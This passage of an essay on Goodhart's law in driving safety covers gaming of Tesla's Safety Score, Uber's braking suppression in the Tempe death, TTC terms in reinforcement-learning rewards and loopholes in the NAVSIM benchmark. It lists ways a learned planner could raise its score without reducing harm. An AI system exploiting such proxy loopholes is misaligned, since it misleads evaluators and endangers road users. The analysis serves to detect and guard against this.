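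Hard braking has by far the largest effect on the score per percentage point. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* defines hard braking (H) as the time spent braking above 0.3 g divided by the time spent braking above 0.1 g. If version 3.0 keeps that definition, a driver who brakes for 200 seconds in a day, including two seconds of hard braking, scores 95. A driver with the same two seconds of hard braking but only 100 seconds of braking in total scores 89. Drivers can therefore raise their score after a hard stop by adding gentle ones, although the hard stop was just as dangerous.

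Some owners soon looked for such methods. Vice quoted a driver who said he was improving his score by "not braking for the cyclist who crossed against the red", and by driving round the block a few times before going home. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive*, another owner described stopping quickly for a yellow light and scoring 97 that day instead of 100. InsideEVs covered a filmed test in which the score took points off for a driver's braking, turning and following, but not for speeding, ignoring red lights or failing to signal.

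The test shows that running a red light could protect a score, but the evidence that drivers did so to avoid a hard-braking mark is weak. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s FSD Safety Score Is Finding Out Who Will Tolerate FSD* (2021) attacked headlines claiming that people would run red lights for this reason. Those headlines were based on predictions in Consumer Reports, and the cyclist story is one man's account of his own driving. InsideEVs' *It's Not Just You* adds that some owners avoided certain roads or times of day, but it starts from a satirical video.

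A proper study would compare how often owners ran red lights before and after the score appeared, and would include owners who had no interest in the FSD test. Tesla is well placed to do this because many of its cars detect traffic lights.

Manheim and Garrabrant would class the reported behaviour as adversarial, specifically as a cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In both cases, people who are rewarded for a measure change something that it leaves out.

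Tesla has since closed some of the gaps. Cars with newer hardware no longer count braking against the driver when they detect a yellow light. According to Drive Tesla Canada, version 2.0 of the score added penalties for driving above 85 mph and for driving without a seat belt. The formula still has no term for running a red light.

With version 3.0, Tesla also began giving every mile driven with FSD engaged a score of 100 and averaging those miles with the driver's own. Someone who scores 80 on their own driving but uses FSD for 90% of their miles gets a combined score of 98. That driver may well be safer with FSD on, but the 100 is fixed, so Tesla would assign it even if FSD crashed more often than the driver.

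### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat. The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

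| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discards her earlier movements at each switch |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software starts "action suppression" |
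| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

Action suppression delayed emergency braking by one second when avoiding a collision needed more than 7 m/s² of braking, or a faster build-up of braking than the software allowed. During that second the software checked the hazard again, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

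If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car could therefore brake at 6 m/s² for a hazard that required it, but for a more urgent one that required 9 m/s², it went a second without braking and then slowed gradually.

The car was about 22 m from the point of impact when suppression began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 18 mph. On Monfort and Mueller's pedestrian curve, that lowers the risk of death from 34% to under 1%. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have been just enough to stop it in time. These figures assume immediate full braking. With the software's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit the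 pedestrian at about 35 mph.

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, because braking hard can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 12 m apart, and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver can stop in time if the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², but not if it brakes at 7 m/s². In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed unnecessary braking.

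A crash count could still make suppression look better than it was. Suppose 999 of 1,000 emergency alarms are false, and one needless stop in 500 causes a rear-end crash, each with a 0.1% chance of a death. Braking every time would cause about two crashes and 0.002 expected deaths. Suppressing the braking would prevent both crashes but allow the car to hit one pedestrian at 39 mph. Crashes would fall from two to one, but expected deaths would rise from 0.002 to 0.34.

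This resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's causal mechanism, in which someone changes the measure without changing what it is meant to reflect. Uber reduced needless braking by blocking the brakes, which left the software just as likely to misjudge a hazard. But the NTSB describes only a concern about false alarms and no numerical target for them, so the Tempe case is a looser example of Goodhart's law than Tesla's score.

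The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had increased the risk of testing by not having the car brake when a crash was unavoidable, and by switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

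Press accounts differ on why Uber disabled Volvo's braking. Streetsblog (2019) wrote that Uber did it to prevent stop-and-go driving, which suggests a concern with passenger comfort. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* attributed it to possible interference between Volvo's radar and Uber's sensors. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary report as saying the aim was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The NTSB did not name a ride-comfort target among the crash's causes and contributing factors.

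### How TTC enters a reward

Drivers and engineers find gaps in a score by thinking about it. Learning software can find them by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy chooses actions in a simulator, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. A simple reward for a driving policy might be:

reward = metres travelled − 100 × collisions − 2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5)

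The simulator calculates the last term several times a second. This penalty is zero while TTC is above 1.5 s and rises to 2 as TTC falls to zero. Collisions are rare, so a policy learns slowly from the collision term alone. The TTC term gives a much earlier signal that the policy is getting too close.

The weights can be badly wrong. With this reward, leaving the TTC term aside, a policy that crashed every 200 m would score higher than a parked car, because each crash cancels only 100 m of progress. American drivers go about 526,000 miles, or 850 million metres, between reported crashes. The penalty would have to be about 850 million for a policy with that crash rate to score no better than a parked car.

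W. Bradley Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to published research in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They devised eight sanity checks for rewards and found flaws in nearly all they examined. The rewards they could test for risk tolerance allowed crash rates far above those of human drivers. They used other checks to look for loopholes that a policy could learn to exploit, and for rewards that researchers had adjusted by trial and error until the car seemed to drive well.

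That review covers an earlier period, when each team typically wrote its own reward. Many researchers now train planners, the programs that choose a car's path, on a shared benchmark score. TTC can also enter training through labels. For *AgentDrive*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) simulated driving scenarios, calculated measures such as minimum TTC, and used rules to label each run as safe, unsafe or inefficient. A model trained on such labels learns safety as those rules define it.

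### The NAVSIM score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced one of the most widely used benchmarks for planners. The planner receives up to 1.5 seconds of recorded sensor data from a real drive and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score for each scene is:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

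PDMS stands for Predictive Driver Model Score. NC is 0 after a collision that the rules count as the car's fault (0.5 if the car hit a static object), and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Both are otherwise 1. EP measures progress against a safe reference, and C measures comfort. The TTC term is 1 if TTC stays above a set threshold throughout the four seconds, and 0 otherwise.

A safe and comfortable plan with 90% of the reference progress scores 0.96. If its TTC dips below the threshold for a tenth of a second, the score falls to 0.54. But the score doesn't depend on how far TTC stays above the threshold or on how severe a collision is. A plan that hits a pedestrian scores zero whether the car is going 5 mph or 50 mph.

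A collision sets the score for its scene to zero, regardless of progress in that scene. But because the total is an average over many scenes, more progress in other scenes can offset the loss. In results that Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compiled in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, the planner SafeDrive lost 0.5 points on the collision term and DriveSuprim lost 1.4. DriveSuprim still had the higher total, 93.5 against 91.6, mainly because it made more progress.

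The second version of the benchmark also multiplies the score by terms for traffic lights and driving direction, according to *SparseDriveV2* (2026). In the first version, a planner could run a red light without losing a point. The TTC term's share of the weighted average fell from 5/12 to 5/16 in the second version. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) reports that version 2 also waives the penalty for any fault the human driver in the recording also committed. This avoids penalising planners for errors in the data, but it also removes the TTC penalty in scenes where the human driver came dangerously close to someone.

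### Whether the gains hold in closed-loop tests

The winner of NAVSIM's 2024 competition, Hydra-MDP, learned to predict the terms of the score for many candidate paths. It combined these predictions with a measure of how closely each path resembled human driving, then picked the best path. It scored 91.3 on the public leaderboard, against 83.9 for a strong baseline without this method and 94.8 for human drivers. Later planners developed the idea further. *DriveDPO* (2025) trains on preferences between safer and less safe paths, and *SparseDriveV2* relies on scoring a large set of candidates.

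A good NAVSIM score does not by itself show that a planner can drive. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not rerun the planner during the four seconds, and that other road users don't react to it. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a whole route in a simulator and must deal with its own earlier mistakes and with traffic that reacts to it. Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes. Five of the eight planners they compared are shown here.

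| Planner | NAVSIM score | TTC term | Progress term | Closed-loop driving score | Routes completed without an infraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60% |

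Planners that scored higher on NAVSIM generally did better in closed loop, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two scores. This is the best evidence that training on the NAVSIM score has produced real gains in simulated driving. But with only eight planners, the 95% range is about 0.5 to 0.98, and the correlation is only 0.6 among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores. DriveSuprim came within 1.3 points of the human NAVSIM score but failed to complete 40% of the closed-loop routes cleanly.

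The TTC term alone had a correlation of 0.59, which is not statistically significant with only eight planners. Their scores on it all fell between 92.9 and 97.2, which leaves little variation to correlate. The progress term had a correlation of 0.83.

SafeDrive had the best results on collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision, but it ranked only fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the version of the test they used leaves those penalties out of the driving score. They also note that their study can't establish causes.

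The closed-loop driving score is also a proxy. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5. A planner that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian gets the same score as one that stops safely halfway. A comparison between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive therefore can't show whether either predicts injuries on real roads.

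*NAVSIM* included a larger test, with 151 planners. Its score tracked closed-loop results better than the older method of measuring how far a planned path strays from the human driver's. But only 12 of the planners used this scoring function to choose their paths, so the test mostly shows how well the score works when planners aren't optimizing for it.

Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal mechanism is one reason the link could weaken afterwards. Replayed traffic is realistic as long as the car drives much as the recorded person did. A planner searching for the highest score may find paths far from anything in the recording, such as cutting in closely ahead of another car. In the replay, that car continues exactly as before, but on a real road its driver might brake or swerve.

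The regressional mechanism is simpler. The system that scores highest in any comparison is partly lucky. When the benchmark's developers trained the same planner several times from different random starting points, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points. The best of 20 such runs would score about one point above average, and part of that point would be luck on this set of scenes. Some leading planners differ by close to one point.

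### Ways to raise a score without reducing harm

An all-or-nothing threshold doesn't reward a planner for leaving a larger margin. Suppose the TTC threshold is 1 s, and a planned path ends with the car travelling at 20 m/s, 22 m behind a stationary lorry. The TTC is 1.1 s, so the path gets full marks. But to stop in time, the car would have to brake at 9.1 m/s² from the next instant, which few cars can do on an ordinary road, and the crash would come about a second after the scoring ended.

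Steering can also improve a score while moving the danger to another road user. If a car closing on a slow van changes lanes, its simple TTC becomes infinite because the van is no longer ahead. A motorcyclist in the other lane may then have to brake hard. Two-dimensional TTC would detect some of these cases, but a reward that penalises only the car's own hard braking would not.

NAVSIM doesn't penalize a planner for certain collisions in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, so the planner can cause one by stopping suddenly without lowering its score. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that this gives little importance to what happens behind the car.

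| Way to raise the score | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Stay just above the threshold | Argued from the formula |
| Steer instead of braking | Argued from the formula |
| Stop where others hit the car from behind | Such crashes are common for automated cars, but the link to a score is only argued |
| Run a red light that the formula leaves out | A driver filmed the gap in Tesla's score, but its use by other drivers rests on anecdotes |
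| Fail to brake for a cyclist | One driver's report |
| Add easy driving to dilute a hard stop | One driver's report |
| Block braking to avoid false alarms | Observed at Uber, though without a known numerical target |

The entries about people and firms have better support than those about learned planners. For planners, the formulas show what a policy could gain, and Wang and colleagues show that rankings can change between tests, but neither shows that a planner has learned a particular way to exploit a proxy.

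### Safeguards

One safeguard is to keep some measures out of training. Engineers might train a planner on TTC, then check its post-encroachment times and the braking it needs to avoid contact. If TTC improves by 30% but the other measures don't improve, the planner has probably learned to raise TTC without driving more safely. This check works only while the other measures don't influence development. They become targets too if, for example, the company uses them to choose its next release. All the measures may also miss the same dangers, since none of them counts a pedestrian the sensors fail to detect.

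Analysts can also look for events that pile up just past a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 s and a fleet has 190 encounters with a minimum TTC between 1.4 and 1.6 s. If nothing special happens at 1.5 s, about half should fall on each side, give or take 7. A count of 140 just above and 50 just below would be very unlikely by chance. The cause could be innocent, such as an emergency brake that activates at 1.5 s, so the analyst would need to examine the individual encounters. This check takes little effort and needs no crashes, but it can't detect risk that has moved somewhere the measure doesn't cover.

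Re-estimating the number of crashes per conflict after each release tests the assumption that matters most. In the earlier example, 3 million miles gave a 79% chance of detecting that this ratio had tripled. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take five months to cover that distance, so a company that updates its software monthly would replace each version long before the test ended. It could pool data from several versions, but the good releases might then mask a bad one.

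Using several measures together makes a score harder to exploit if a gain in one can't offset a loss in another. Tesla's formula and NAVSIM's weighted average both allow such offsets. A stricter rule would approve a release only if no measure got significantly worse. But with 20 independent measures tested at the 5% level, an equally safe release would fail at least one test 64% of the time. The company would have to use a stricter significance level for each test, which would make small deteriorations easier to miss.

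An audit against injuries is the only one of these safeguards that measures harm directly. It also catches problems that nobody thought to measure, if they injure enough people. It is slow, because showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate takes about 161 million miles of driving, which Waymo can manage but most of its competitors can't. The auditors also need records that the company doesn't control, such as police reports, hospital data and insurance claims.

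For a small fleet, the most practical combination is to pool crash data across releases and, at every release, check pile-ups and measures the software wasn't trained on. The company can add an injury audit once the fleet has driven far enough. Until then, it can't know from its proxy scores how many people its software will hurt.

### When tuning to a proxy helps

Trying to improve a proxy can still improve safety, despite Goodhart's law. CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) describes how the score made its writer obsess over how he braked, turned and followed other cars. Keeping a longer distance gives a driver more time to react, whatever the motive. The wider claim in the title is a bet, with no more data behind it than the stories about red lights.

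Automatic emergency braking provides much stronger evidence. These systems typically estimate the time left before a collision, a measure much like TTC, and brake when it becomes too short. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often and had 56% fewer such crashes with injuries. With a warning alone, the reductions were 27% and 20%.

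Automatic braking systems improve time-to-collision by slowing the car, which also makes any remaining impact less severe. A driver who runs a red light to protect a Safety Score does nothing to reduce the danger. Cicchino also measured the braking systems' benefit in crashes and injuries, rather than in the measures engineers had used to trigger the brakes.

The Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg had an automatic emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off. After the crash, Uber made the system available while its own software was driving. It also changed that software to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could no longer prevent a collision.
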